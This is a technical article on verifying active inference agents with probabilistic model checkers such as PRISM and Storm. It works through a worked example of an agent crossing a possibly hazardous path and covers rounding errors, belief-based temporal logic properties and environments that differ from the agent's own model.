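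The agent's own A and B arrays appear only inside $\sigma$ and $f$. Everything marked "env" comes from the environment model, even when its values equal the agent's.

Step 2 needs the whole distribution over actions. The pymdp function `sample_action` returns only one action, which is right for a simulation but loses the other branches. If the agent always takes the most probable action, $\sigma$ assigns probability 1 to that action, and the user must check how the code breaks ties.

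Existing software can list the chain's states and transitions. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates Stormvogel, a Python library that works with Storm, on a children's board game about picking fruit before a raven arrives. The user writes a Python function that returns a state's successors and their probabilities. Stormvogel calls it repeatedly until no new states appear, then converts the model for Storm. A small version of the game has 90 states and the full game about 22,500. For an active inference agent, the function would call the agent's code instead of applying the rules of a game. If the agent could reach infinitely many beliefs, Stormvogel would keep finding new states until it reached a size limit set by the user.

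Storm can also hold a controller fixed automatically, if Storm computed that controller. In the same tutorial, the controller most likely to win the game picks all the cherries with probability 0.77, while the controller most likely to pick all the cherries does so with probability 0.91. Fixing the controller takes a single command because Storm's controller is a table that maps states to actions. A pymdp agent has no such table until steps 2 to 5 produce one.

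### The crossing example

An agent faces a path that is either clear or hazardous, each with probability 0.5, and the path's condition doesn't change during the run. At each decision, the agent can look, which gives a reading that is right 80% of the time, or cross, which ends the run. Crossing always succeeds on a clear path and always ends in a crash on a hazardous one. The agent gets two decisions, and if it looks both times, the run ends without a crossing.

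The agent's generative model matches this world. Its preferences, in nats, are +2 for having crossed, −6 for a crash and 0 for everything else, including both readings. The agent scores each action one step ahead and samples one from the softmax of the scores. It doesn't use habits or pymdp's optional second softmax.

At a belief of 0.5, a reading is expected to bring $0.693 - 0.500 = 0.193$ nats of information about the path, so looking scores −0.193. Crossing settles the question completely, a gain of 0.693, but its expected preference is $0.5 \cdot 2 + 0.5 \cdot (-6) = -2$. It therefore scores $2 - 0.693 = 1.307$. With two options, the softmax reduces to

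$$P(\text{cross}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\gamma\,(G_{\text{cross}} - G_{\text{look}})\big)}$$

At precision 4 the exponent is $4 \cdot 1.5 = 6$, and the probability of crossing is about 1 in 404. The other beliefs work the same way:

| Belief in "clear" | Score of looking | Score of crossing | P(cross), precision 1 | P(cross), precision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.193 | 1.307 | 0.182 | 0.0025 |
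| 0.8 | −0.126 | −0.900 | 0.684 | 0.957 |
| 0.2 | −0.126 | 3.900 | 0.018 | 0.0000001 |

After a "clear" reading, the expected preference accounts for only 0.4 of the 0.9 in favour of crossing. The other 0.5 comes from information gain, since the agent would learn by crossing whether the path was hazardous.

Pairing the true path with the belief and the decision number gives a chain with ten states. At precision 4 it looks like this:

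| State | Next state and probability |
|---|---|
| Start | clear path, belief 0.5: 0.5; hazardous path, belief 0.5: 0.5 |
| Clear, belief 0.5, first decision | crossed: 0.0025; belief 0.8: 0.7980; belief 0.2: 0.1995 |
| Hazardous, belief 0.5, first decision | crashed: 0.0025; belief 0.8: 0.1995; belief 0.2: 0.7980 |
| Clear, belief 0.8, second decision | crossed: 0.957; not crossed: 0.043 |
| Hazardous, belief 0.8, second decision | crashed: 0.957; not crossed: 0.043 |
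| Clear, belief 0.2, second decision | crossed: 0.0000001; not crossed: the rest |
| Hazardous, belief 0.2, second decision | crashed: 0.0000001; not crossed: the rest |
| Crossed, crashed, not crossed | itself: 1 |

PRISM variables hold whole numbers, so the listing gives each belief an index:

```
dtmc
const double q0 = 0.002477;      // P(cross) at belief 0.5, precision 4
const double q1 = 0.956717;      // P(cross) at belief 0.8
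const double q2 = 0.0000001014;  // P(cross) at belief 0.2
module crossing
  t   : [0..3] init 0;  // start, first decision, second decision, over
  haz : [0..1] init 0;  // true path: clear, hazardous
  b   : [0..2] init 0;  // belief in "clear": 0.5, 0.8, 0.2
  out : [0..2] init 0;  // not crossed, crossed, crashed
  [] t=0 -> 0.5:(haz'=0)&(t'=1) + 0.5:(haz'=1)&(t'=1);
  [] t=1 & haz=0 -> q0:(out'=1)&(t'=3)
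                  + (1-q0)*0.8:(b'=1)&(t'=2) + (1-q0)*0.2:(b'=2)&(t'=2);
  [] t=1 & haz=1 -> q0:(out'=2)&(t'=3)
                  + (1-q0)*0.2:(b'=1)&(t'=2) + (1-q0)*0.8:(b'=2)&(t'=2);
  [] t=2 & b=1 -> q1:(out'=1+haz)&(t'=3) + (1-q1):(t'=3);
  [] t=2 & b=2 -> q2:(out'=1+haz)&(t'=3) + (1-q2):(t'=3);
  [] t=3 -> true;
endmodule
label "crash" = (out=2);
```

The 0.8 and 0.2 in the two lines for `t=1` set the true accuracy of the readings. The accuracy that the agent *assumes* is implicit in the three crossing probabilities and in the meaning of `b`. Changing only one of these accuracies gives an agent that is wrong about how accurate its sensor is, a case that a later section examines.

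PRISM would build 17 states from this listing, because `haz` and `b` keep their values after the run has ended. The extra states are harmless, and a checker can remove them by bisimulation minimisation, which merges states that behave identically. If only crashes matter, six states are enough, because every state with a clear path has a crash probability of zero. Volk and colleagues report that this kind of merging shrinks the fruit game model by 95%.

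The query `P=? [ F "crash" ]` asks for the crash probability. Only the hazardous half of the runs can crash, so it is

$$0.5 \cdot (0.0025 + 0.1995 \cdot 0.957 + 0.7980 \cdot 0.0000001) \approx 0.097$$

Across all controllers, the crash probability in this world ranges from 0, for an agent that never crosses, to 0.5, for one that always does. The closed-loop chain narrows that range to a single number, which depends on the precision:

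| Precision | Crash probability |
|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.153 |
| 2 | 0.102 |
| 3 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 0.097 |
| No randomness | 0.100 |

More precision is therefore not always safer. The crash probability is lowest near precision 3.1 and then rises slowly towards 0.1. Randomness makes the agent sometimes cross without looking, which causes crashes, and sometimes look again after a "clear" reading and run out of decisions, which prevents some crashes. The score gap against blind crossing is 1.50, while the gap in favour of crossing after a "clear" reading is only 0.77. As precision increases, blind crossing therefore disappears sooner, and for a while only the repeated looking remains. An agent that hesitates also completes fewer crossings, so a designer would hardly choose precision 3 on this evidence alone.

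Simulation is a good way to catch mistakes in the chain. If the real agent runs 10,000 times at precision 4, the share of runs that crash should fall between about 0.091 and 0.103 in 95% of such experiments. A result of 0.15 would mean the chain and the code describe different agents. But 10,000 runs could not reliably distinguish 0.097 from the 0.100 of the agent without randomness, whereas the chain gives the difference directly.

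### Merging too much or too little

Step 5 depends on a test of whether two states are the same. Volk and colleagues warn that this test must use all the information needed to tell states apart, and they leave it to the user to ensure that it does.

The clock in the crossing example is easy to forget because the agent chooses using only its belief, while the environment imposes the limit of two decisions. A "clear" reading followed by a "hazard" reading returns the belief to 0.5. Without the clock, the program would merge this state with the starting state, and the agent could keep looking forever. This would give it more chances to receive a misleading reading on a hazardous path, where the probability that "clear" readings ever outnumber "hazard" readings is $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. The agent without randomness would therefore crash with probability 0.125, up from 0.100. The chain would also become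 infinite, because further "hazard" readings push the belief down to 0.06, 0.015 and so on.

Rounding errors cause the opposite problem. After the same two conflicting readings, ordinary floating-point arithmetic may return a belief of 0.5000000000000001 instead of 0.5. A strict comparison then treats this as a new state, and the chain fills up with near-copies. The answer is still correct, but the chain can become much larger than necessary.

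Rounding the beliefs to a few decimals fixes that but can do more damage. After three "clear" readings in a row, the belief is 0.985. Rounded to one decimal, it becomes 1.0, and Bayes' rule never moves a belief away from certainty. A "hazard" reading would bring the real agent's belief back to 0.94, but the rounded agent's belief would stay at 1.0 whatever the later readings were.

Exact fractions avoid both errors. Bayes' rule only multiplies, adds and divides, so if all entries in A, B and D are fractions, every exact belief is also a fraction, such as 1/2, 4/5, 16/17 or 64/65. The user can also identify each belief by how far the "clear" readings are ahead. Neither method generally works for an agent with approximate beliefs, because pymdp's update uses logarithms and exponentials. For such an agent, the user has to run the agent's own code, merge beliefs that differ by less than a tiny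 tolerance, and check that a smaller tolerance gives the same result.

### Softmax probabilities are not fractions

The action probabilities cause a separate problem because the softmax raises $e$ to a power, which usually gives an irrational number such as 0.0024766…. The user has to truncate this number, so Storm's exact mode calculates without error, but for an agent with slightly different probabilities.

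With a deadline, this hardly matters. The total error is at most the sum of the errors in the individual decisions, so two decisions with errors of around $10^{-16}$ leave the crash probability correct to about 15 decimal places. Without a deadline, small errors can build up over a long run. To account for them, the checker can be given a lower and an upper limit for each probability. Storm can then compute the result for the least favourable and the most favourable values within those limits. In the dice game analysed by Volk and colleagues, each face of the die may have a probability anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36, and the best chance of winning is 0.43 in the least favourable case and 0.80 in the most favourable. Intervals that only have to cover rounding errors are far narrower.

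A more serious error occurs when rounding turns a small probability into zero. At pymdp's default precision of 16, the crossing agent with belief 0.2 crosses with probability about $10^{-28}$. If a program computes the probability of looking first, floating-point arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. Subtracting this from 1 to get the probability of crossing gives 0, and the transition disappears. The checker would then wrongly confirm that the agent *never* crosses after a "hazard" reading. Computing each probability directly from the scores prevents this mistake, but at a high enough precision even that result will be too small for the computer to store.

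### Errors inside the checker

The computed probability can be wrong even if the chain is correct, because value iteration has to stop at some point. For years, tools stopped it when two successive results were close together. Haddad and Monmege showed in 2014 that this rule does not guarantee a result close to the true probability, according to *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Hartmanns, 2021).

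This can easily happen with an agent that uses a softmax. Suppose an agent has a 2-in-10-million chance of crossing at each step and otherwise waits, and half of all crossings end in a crash. It will cross eventually, so the probability of ever crashing is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0 and reaches $10^{-7}$ after one round. A program that stops once the change is below $10^{-6}$, the default precision in Storm, would stop there and report a crash probability of practically zero. A program that checks the relative change would run longer but still stop at about 0.083.

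Interval iteration avoids this by keeping both a lower and an upper bound for every state and stopping only when they are close enough. In the waiting example, the upper bound is still 0.9999999 after one round, so the method continues. It would need about 70 million rounds to bring the bounds within $10^{-6}$ of each other, whereas solving the single equation directly is almost instant. Hensel and colleagues list interval iteration among Storm's options, along with two newer methods that serve the same purpose. The chain for the crossing example has no loops before the run ends, so value iteration finishes in three rounds and the stopping rule causes no error.

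However, interval iteration still uses rounded numbers. Hartmanns tested PRISM, Storm and a third checker, mcsta, on a small Markov chain in which the probability of reaching the target is $0.5 + 10^{-18}$. This violates the requirement that the probability be at most 0.5. With their default settings, PRISM and Storm both reported that the requirement was met, as did Storm with a supposedly sound method and mcsta with interval iteration. PRISM and Storm gave the right verdict when they used exact fractions. Hartmanns's remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value always stays between them.

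A difference of $10^{-18}$ will rarely matter to a robot, but it can change the verdict when a probability falls exactly on a requirement's threshold. The crossing agent without randomness crashes with probability exactly 0.1, so it violates the requirement "below 0.1". If a user enters the chance of a misleading reading as `1-0.8`, floating-point arithmetic makes it 0.19999999999999996. Half of that is below 0.1, so the agent passes. At precision 16, the agent's true crash probability is 0.0999996, which meets the requirement by less than $10^{-6}$. A result that is only guaranteed to within $10^{-6}$ cannot confirm this. It is sensible to use exact fractions, or to ask whether an agent with so little margin should be approved.

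The checker may also contain programming errors. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) mention two in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*. The published description of one sound method had an omission that affected 1 of 78 benchmark models, and mcsta's interval iteration for expected rewards never finished on some inputs. They wrote a version of interval iteration for reachability probabilities and used a proof assistant to verify it from the mathematics down to the low-level code, including the rounding. They built it into mcsta, where its speed was competitive with existing tools. The proof covers only the solution of the equations, so the result can still be wrong if the user merged the wrong beliefs.

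### Compiling belief-desire-intention agents for PRISM and Storm

Researchers have already carried out most of this procedure for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs organised around what the agent takes to be true, what it wants to achieve and which plans it has started. In *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues translate programs written in CAN, a BDI language, into Markov decision processes. Each state consists of the agent's beliefs, the events it has yet to handle and its partly completed plans. The tool BigraphER applies CAN's rules to generate the reachable states, then exports them to PRISM and Storm.

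In one example, a robot has to wrap two products and move them to storage before they decay. Wrapping and moving a product each fail 30% of the time with cheap wrapping and 10% of the time with expensive wrapping. The highest probability of handling both products successfully is $0.9^4 = 0.6561$, since four actions have to succeed, all with expensive wrapping. If at least one product must have cheap wrapping, the highest probability is $0.7^2 \cdot 0.9^2 = 0.3969$. If both must have it, the probability is 0, because the deadlines rule that out. The lowest probability of success is also 0, since careless scheduling can miss the deadlines.

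A second example exposed an error that testing could easily miss. A rover has to visit two sites, and all its movements succeed, yet the lowest probability of completing both visits is 0. The rover can drive to the first site, switch to the other task before doing the experiment, drive to the second site and switch back, until it has used up the plans it needs. The model checker found this error because it checked every order in which the agent could work on its tasks.

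Archibald and colleagues leave that order open on purpose, so their results are ranges over all possible schedules. An active inference agent already has a rule for every choice, so it is more like the agents in the group's earlier work, where the user fixed the schedule in advance.

A more fundamental difference between the two kinds of belief is that, in this translation, a BDI agent cannot be mistaken about the world, because its actions change its beliefs directly and the model has no separate true state. In the crossing example, by contrast, the active inference agent can be mistaken, and at precision 4 almost 99% of crashes come from the one state in which the path is hazardous and the agent believes with 80% confidence that it is clear.

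## Properties of belief updates and action choice that can be checked

A designer cannot tell from the crash probability of 0.097 why crashes happen. To find out, a verifier can label the state in which the agent is 80% sure that a hazardous path is clear, then check properties that refer to that state. The figures for the crossing example below are again hand calculations, not published results.

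### Labels that refer to the agent's beliefs

Labels on the chain can refer to the agent's memory as well as the true state. The memory determines the belief, the policy scores and the action probabilities, so any yes-or-no statement that a program can compute from these quantities can be a label. Examples are "the belief in *clear* is at least 0.8", "looking scores better than crossing" and "the agent crosses with probability above 1%". Ordinary temporal logic can then express properties of the agent's beliefs and decisions as well as its effects on the world.

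Robot planners already use labels of this kind. *Planning with SiMBA* (2022) defines a function from beliefs to labels, in which the label for a region is true if the robot is in that region with probability above $1-\alpha$. Because the inequality is strict, an agent whose belief is exactly 0.8 doesn't count as sure when the threshold is 0.8, and a query about misplaced confidence in the crossing example would return 0. A threshold that no reachable belief equals, such as 0.79, is safer.

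Labels on the agent's current belief add no states to the chain, but a statement about the past, such as "the agent has looked at least once", may need an extra variable. A Markov chain also doesn't record which action led to a state, so to label actions, a user must either store the last action or refer to the action's probability.

Putting the complicated part of a requirement into the label keeps the formula simple, which can reduce the computation needed for checking. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that this computation grows linearly with the formula's length when temporal operators apply only to labels, but doubly exponentially when the operators are nested freely.

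| Formula | Plain meaning | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| `P<=0.05 [ F "sure_but_wrong" ]` | the agent becomes sure of something false in at most 5% of runs | weak evidence, a wrong generative model or a faulty update |
| `P>=1 [ G ("misled" => P>=0.9 [ F<=5 "corrected" ]) ]` | from every misled state, the agent drops the false belief within 5 steps with probability at least 0.9 | beliefs too close to certainty, or an agent that stops gathering evidence |
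| `P=? [ F "sure_and_right" ] / P=? [ F "sure" ]` | of the runs in which the agent becomes sure, the share in which it is right | overconfidence or underconfidence |
| `P<=0.01 [ F<=20 "far_from_exact" ]` | the belief rarely strays far from the exact posterior within 20 steps | an approximation too coarse for this model |
| `P>=0.99 [ F G "believes_truth" ]` | the agent almost always settles on the truth for good | observations that cannot tell the states apart |
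| `P<=0.1 [ F "crash" ]` | at most 10% of runs end in a crash | see which beliefs lead to the crashes |
| `P<=0.001 [ F "crosses_unsure" ]` | the agent rarely crosses when less than 90% sure | preferences that accept too much risk, or too few chances to look |
| `P>=0.99 [ !"crossing" U "looked" ]` | the agent almost always looks before it crosses | low precision, or a blind action that scores too well |
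| `P<=0.01 [ G !"decided" ]` | the agent rarely puts off its decision forever | an overvalued observation, or no acceptable way to stop |

### Checking belief updates

In the PRISM listing for the crossing example, one more line defines misplaced confidence:

```
label "sure_but_wrong" = (haz=1 & b=1);
```

At precision 4, the agent looks first with probability 0.9975, and on a hazardous path a fifth of the readings are "clear". The query `P=? [ F "sure_but_wrong" ]` therefore gives

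$$0.5 \cdot 0.9975 \cdot 0.2 \approx 0.0998$$

When the agent is 80% confident that a hazardous path is clear, it crosses in 95.7% of cases. These crossings account for 0.0954 of the total crash probability of 0.0967. The opposite mistake, 80% confidence that a clear path is hazardous, is equally likely but leads only to a missed crossing.

The agent fails the 5% limit in the table although nothing is wrong with its reasoning. It becomes 80% sure of a clear path in 49.9% of all runs and is right in 39.9% of all runs, so it is right about 80% of the times it is that sure. The agent is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate. To reduce its confident mistakes, the designer has to give it a better sensor, more readings or a stricter standard for crossing.

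Calibration is a conditional probability, which Storm can compute directly or which can be found from two ordinary queries, using the ratio in the table. If the path's condition could change during a run, the agent might be sure and wrong at first but sure and right later, and the first query would count the whole run as right. To avoid this, one can compare the expected number of steps at which the agent is sure and right with the expected number at which it is sure.

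An agent with exact inference and a correct generative model is always calibrated, so a failed calibration check in that setting indicates an approximation error or a bug. However, an agent can pass the check without learning anything, for example by never making an observation and keeping its belief at 0.5. The next section covers agents whose generative model is wrong.

Recovery from a false belief depends on actions as well as inference. Suppose the crossing agent had a third decision and was 80% sure at that point that a hazardous path was clear. With probability 0.8, another reading would be "hazard" and return the belief to 0.5. But the agent asks for another reading only 4.3% of the time, so it corrects its belief within one step with probability $0.043 \cdot 0.8 \approx 0.035$. A test that fed readings to the inference code without letting the agent act would give 0.8. The recovery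 formula in the table also passes trivially if the agent is never misled, so it is worth checking how often the agent is misled.

If an agent's beliefs are approximate, the verifier also needs to check their error. It can do this by running an exact Bayesian filter alongside the agent and storing the filter's belief in the chain as well. The filter doesn't influence the agent. A label such as "far_from_exact" marks the states in which the two beliefs differ by more than a chosen amount.

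The earlier two-coin example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a sensor reports whether the coins match and is right 90% of the time. After it reports "match", the exact belief gives 45% each to two heads and two tails, and 5% to each mixed pair. An agent that keeps a separate belief for each coin starts at 50/50 for both and stays there, because heads and tails on either coin make the reading equally likely when averaged over the other coin. It still considers a match only 50% likely, which is 40 percentage points below the exact probability.

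If the exact filter uses the agent's own A and B arrays, the difference between its beliefs and the agent's measures only approximation error. If it uses the environment model, the difference also includes errors in the agent's model. Adding the filter can make the chain much larger, since many exact beliefs may correspond to one approximate belief.

In a small model, a program can measure the error in the agent's belief without the second filter. It subtracts the lowest possible free energy from the agent's actual free energy, which leaves exactly the divergence between the agent's belief and the posterior. But the calculation starts from the agent's previous belief, which may already be wrong, so it measures only the error of the latest update, not errors accumulated earlier.

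### Checking action choice

The crossing agent easily passes the check that it looks before crossing, which it satisfies in 99.75% of runs. It fails the requirement not to cross when less than 90% sure, violating it in all the runs in which it crosses (48% of the total). Any other controller that crosses would also violate this requirement, because one reading never raises the belief above 0.8. The designer should therefore change the requirement or the number of readings before changing the agent.

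A verifier can also change one part of the agent and repeat a check. Information gain is the natural part to try, since designers often regard it as what makes an active inference agent cautious. Without it, looking scores 0 at every belief, and crossing scores minus its expected preference: 2 at a belief of 0.5, and −0.4 at 0.8. At precision 4 the results are:

| | With information gain | Without it |
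|---|---|---|
| P(cross) before any reading | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |
| P(cross) after a "clear" reading | 0.957 | 0.832 |
| Crash probability | 0.097 | 0.083 |
| Probability of a successful crossing | 0.383 | 0.333 |
| Share of crossings that end in a crash | 20.2% | 20.0% |

Removing the information gain term makes the agent crash less often, because the term favours crossing, which is the more informative of the two actions. If the agent chose actions without randomness, it would cross when it was about 69% sure that the path was clear, compared with 75% if the term were removed. If the agent could not tell afterwards whether the path had been hazardous, the term would favour looking instead.

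The agent crosses less often, and about a fifth of its crossings still end in a crash, so the lower crash probability is little evidence that it has become better at choosing when to cross. A crash requirement therefore needs to be checked together with a success requirement, because an agent that never moves satisfies the crash requirement.

"Without information gain" also needs a precise definition, because two engineers could both report removing the information term and get different agents. De Vries and colleagues note that leaving out the information-seeking terms of their formula gives KL control, an older method that scores only risk. For the crossing agent, keeping risk over observations and deleting ambiguity gives a crash probability of 0.075 instead of 0.083. The risk term still rewards the agent for expecting varied observations, which makes an unpredictable reading attractive.

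An agent can seek information forever only if it has no deadline. If the crossing agent can look any number of times and always takes the action with the best score, it crosses as soon as "clear" readings outnumber the others by one. On a hazardous path, this never happens in three quarters of the runs, so the query `P=? [ G !"decided" ]` returns $0.5 \cdot 0.75 = 0.375$.

The agent keeps looking because crossing scores badly and it has no other action available, not because it is curious. Once "hazard" readings are three ahead, another look is worth only 0.013 nats of information, compared with 0.193 at the start. Adding a "turn back" action would therefore be a more sensible repair than reducing the agent's interest in information. With a label such as "looks for less than 0.02 nats", a model checker could find this case automatically.

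Sensitivity to precision takes one check per value, or a formula that covers them all. Parametric model checking, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, leaves some probabilities as symbols and returns an expression. If $q_0$, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of crossing at beliefs 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the crash probability is

$$0.5\,q_0 + (1-q_0)(0.1\,q_1 + 0.4\,q_2)$$

The softmax gives the three numbers for any precision. With the agent's original scores, the requirement "at most 0.1" fails at precision 2 and holds from about 2.2 upwards. At precision 4, raising the probability of crossing blind by one percentage point adds about 0.004 to the crash probability, four times as much as the same increase in the probability of crossing after a "clear" reading.

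### Why a softmax agent fails "never" requirements

The softmax never reduces a policy's probability to zero, and the lowest value it can give is easy to calculate. With $N$ policies, equal habits and a gap of $\Delta$ between the best and worst scores, each policy has probability at least

$$\frac{1}{N}\, e^{-\gamma \Delta}$$

After a "hazard" reading, the crossing agent at precision 4 still crosses about once in 10 million times, so the requirement `P<=0 [ F "crosses_after_hazard" ]` is false.

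A softmax agent can follow every path that any controller could follow, even if only very rarely. It therefore satisfies a requirement that a bad event in the world have probability zero only if no controller could cause that event. The agent's preferences and precision don't affect the result, so checking such a requirement tests only the environment and not how well the agent chooses.

Even a small probability of error per decision adds up over many decisions. If an agent makes one decision per second and errs once in 10 million decisions, the first error comes after 116 days on average. The probability of at least one error reaches 0.001 after 10,000 decisions, which takes less than three hours.

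The crossing example without a deadline is the extreme case. At precision 4, an agent that is almost certain of a hazard still crosses about once in 26 billion decisions. Because it never stops deciding, it eventually crosses every hazardous path, so its crash probability is 0.5, the same as the worst possible controller's. The agent without randomness crashes with probability 0.125. Both probabilities are correct, but the 0.5 figure depends on waits far longer than any robot would operate.

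A useful requirement therefore has a deadline and a positive probability limit, such as `P<=0.001 [ F<=10000 "error" ]`. The designer can also calculate the precision an agent needs to meet a given limit. The crossing agent, for example, needs a precision of at least $\ln(999{,}999)/1.5 \approx 9.2$ to keep its probability of crossing blind at its first decision to at most one in a million.

A requirement that something never happens can hold if the agent always takes its most probable action, as pymdp agents do by default, or if a dangerous action is unavailable.

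### Distribution temporal logic

Temporal formulas that combine statements about beliefs and the world are older than these examples. Jones, Schwager and Belta (2013), in *Technical Report*, defined distribution temporal logic for POMDPs, whose basic statements are state predicates and belief predicates. A state predicate, such as "the path is hazardous", holds when the hidden state lies in a given set. A belief predicate holds when a given function of the belief is below zero, and this can be any function that maps a distribution to a number.

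In one example, an agent flips one of three coins, which land heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, to work out which coin it has. It should flip until the entropy of its belief falls below 0.8 bits and then name the most likely coin. Starting from equal probabilities, four tails in a row lower the entropy from 1.58 to 0.72 bits.

Jones and colleagues show that POCTL*, an earlier logic for partially observable Markov chains, cannot express either half of this instruction. POCTL* can compare the probability of a set of hidden paths with a fixed number, but that probability is a linear function of the belief, so it cannot capture entropy, which is nonlinear. POCTL* also cannot compare the probabilities of two coins with each other, which is necessary to name the most likely coin. On a closed-loop chain, both halves can be written as ordinary labels because a program has already computed the belief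 in every state.

Their version of the logic is "co-safe", meaning that a finite part of a run is always enough to show that the run satisfies a formula. It allows "eventually" and "until" but not "always". According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), the practical advantage of such formulas is that a finite automaton can decide whether they hold by reading the run step by step.

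Jones and colleagues evaluate a formula on one recorded run, for which the actions, observations and beliefs are known but the hidden states are not. Their procedure has two stages:

1. It replaces each state predicate with the weaker condition that the belief gives the set some probability, and runs the automaton on the sequence of beliefs. If the automaton rejects, the formula has probability zero and the procedure stops.
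2. Otherwise, it lists every sequence of hidden states that could have produced the observations and calculates the probability of each one given the *whole* record. It adds up the probabilities of the sequences that satisfy the formula.

Suppose a crossing agent's record contains one "clear" reading, and the formula is "at some point the agent is 80% sure the path is clear when it is hazardous". Given that reading, the path is hazardous with probability 0.2, so the formula also has probability 0.2. If the record continues with a crash, the path must have been hazardous, and the formula's probability rises to 1. The closed-loop chain doesn't need this hindsight because it includes the true state. A real robot's log doesn't include the true state, so the logic is a natural way to check the same properties after deployment, as long as the model used for the hindsight is right.

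The paper tests this on a simulated rescue robot that searches two rooms with noisy sensors, carries survivors out of danger and has to finish with little uncertainty about either room. In 250 runs, one strategy switched rooms at fixed times and the other switched when the entropy was low enough:

| | Fixed times | Entropy threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability that the run satisfied the formula | 0.855 | 0.992 |
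| Share of runs in which all survivors ended up safe | 0.86 | 0.916 |

Jones and colleagues consider the two rows close enough for the first to be a reasonable measure of performance. That seems generous for the entropy strategy, where the gap of almost 8 percentage points is too large to be chance in 250 runs. A robot's designer would also care more about how many robots survive than about the formula.

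They left model checking for the logic to future research. Much of the later work on belief-based logics focuses on designing controllers instead of verifying existing ones. *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) designs controllers for tasks that concern a robot's beliefs about target locations. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) plans with Gaussian beliefs and assumes that every future measurement equals its predicted value. This assumption makes planning easier but would be unsuitable for the checks above, because it rules out the misleading readings that cause nearly all the crossing agent's crashes.

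### Verifying belief programs

The closest published work to checking an agent's beliefs with PRISM or Storm is on belief programs, robot programs whose tests refer only to what the robot believes. One such program is "while you are not certain that you have reached the coffee, move east". *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) defines temporal properties for these programs and allows the robot's model to differ from the real world.

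In Liu and Lakemeyer's example, the coffee is at position 2 and the robot starts at 0 or further west. The robot believes it is at 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each attempt to move one unit east succeeds half the time. The robot believes its coffee sensor is perfect, but the sensor misses the coffee 20% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when the robot is one unit away. Liu and Lakemeyer ask how likely the robot is to become certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee. If it starts at 0, it moves to 1 with probability 0.5 and gets a false alarm there with probability 0.1, so the probability is 0.05.

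In all of those runs, the robot is certain but wrong, since it is still one unit short. The properties can refer only to the robot's beliefs, so a designer who wanted the robot to find the coffee might see a higher probability as an improvement. A label that combines belief and true position would expose the mistake.

Liu and Lakemeyer prove that verification is undecidable for belief programs in general. Their proof uses probabilistic automata, machines that read a word letter by letter and change state at random after each letter. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether some word takes it to an accepting state with at least a given probability. A belief program can simulate the machine by having one action per letter and choosing freely among them, so that the robot's belief equals the distribution over the machine's states. An algorithm for deciding whether the belief ever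 reaches a threshold would therefore solve the automaton problem. The result holds even for some programs without sensors.

A step bound makes the problem decidable. Liu and Lakemeyer sort the possible starting situations into finitely many types, build a finite POMDP for each, and replace every statement about beliefs with a label. In the coffee example, the three types are a start at 0, a start at −1, and a start further west. PRISM or Storm can then check each POMDP.

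This works in theory but soon needs a lot of computing resources. *Verifying Belief-Based Programs via Symbolic Dynamic Programming* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that searches for a controller whose probability of success exceeds a given upper limit. If it finds one, the limit is refuted; otherwise the algorithm returns "unknown". In a version of the coffee example with a perfect sensor, it refuted a limit of 0.1 at two steps by finding a controller that succeeds with probability 0.2. At five steps, it ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB.

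An active inference agent with fixed arrays avoids the main difficulty because it leaves no choice open. Even if the agent can reach infinitely many beliefs, a property with a step bound depends on only a finite part of the chain.

### Questions that no formula settles

Both model checking and active inference theory take the agent's preferences as given. De Vries and colleagues start from a supplied distribution over preferred future states. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) also claims that minimising expected free energy ensures that preferred outcomes come about. If "ensures" means "guarantees", the crossing agent is a counterexample, because its preferences, read as a forecast, give a crash a probability below 0.03%, but it crashes in 9.7% of runs.

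Model checking can show the consequences of preferences, which people find easier to judge than the preferences themselves. With preferences of +2 and −6, an agent that chooses actions without randomness will cross at a 31% risk of a crash, even though the numbers look cautious. A designer who finds that risk too high can change −6 to −10 and run the check again. A 31% risk might be reasonable for a cheap drone and unacceptable for a wheelchair, but the chain contains nothing that distinguishes the two cases.

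The same applies to the limits in the table and to the choice between two agents. In 1,000 runs, the agent with information gain makes about 50 more successful crossings and crashes about 13 more times than the agent without it. The checker can calculate both differences to many decimal places, but a person has to decide whether the extra crossings justify the extra crashes.

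## Testing the agent in environments that differ from its own model

The crossing agent crashes with probability 0.097, so it meets a requirement of at most 0.10. That calculation sets the sensor's accuracy to 80% both in the agent's generative model and in the world, so it shows only that the agent meets the requirement if its model is correct.

Suppose the real sensor is right only 60% of the time. Nothing inside the agent changes. After a "clear" reading it still has a belief of 0.8 and still crosses in 95.7% of cases, but 40% of hazardous paths now produce that reading instead of 20%. The crash probability at precision 4 rises to

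$$0.5 \cdot (0.0025 + 0.9975 \cdot 0.4 \cdot 0.957) \approx 0.192$$

and the agent fails by a wide margin. Its calibration fails too, since the path is clear in only 60% of the cases in which the agent is 80% sure of it. (These and the other figures for the crossing agent are again hand calculations.)

It still makes sense to check an agent first in an environment that matches its own generative model. If it fails there, its preferences, inference or action selection need attention, and a more accurate model of the world may not help.

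### Keep the agent fixed and change the world

To test the agent in a different environment, the verifier changes the environment model and keeps the agent's arrays fixed. The closed-loop chain represents the two separately, so the verifier can compute the agent's part once and reuse it for each environment, provided that the table of beliefs covers every observation those environments can produce.

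It is easy to get this wrong in code. If a single constant called `accuracy` sets both the sensor in the world and the agent's A array, changing it to 0.6 creates a different agent, one that knows its sensor is poor:

| Accuracy the agent assumes | True accuracy | Crash probability | Probability of a successful crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.097 | 0.383 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.192 | 0.288 |
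| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
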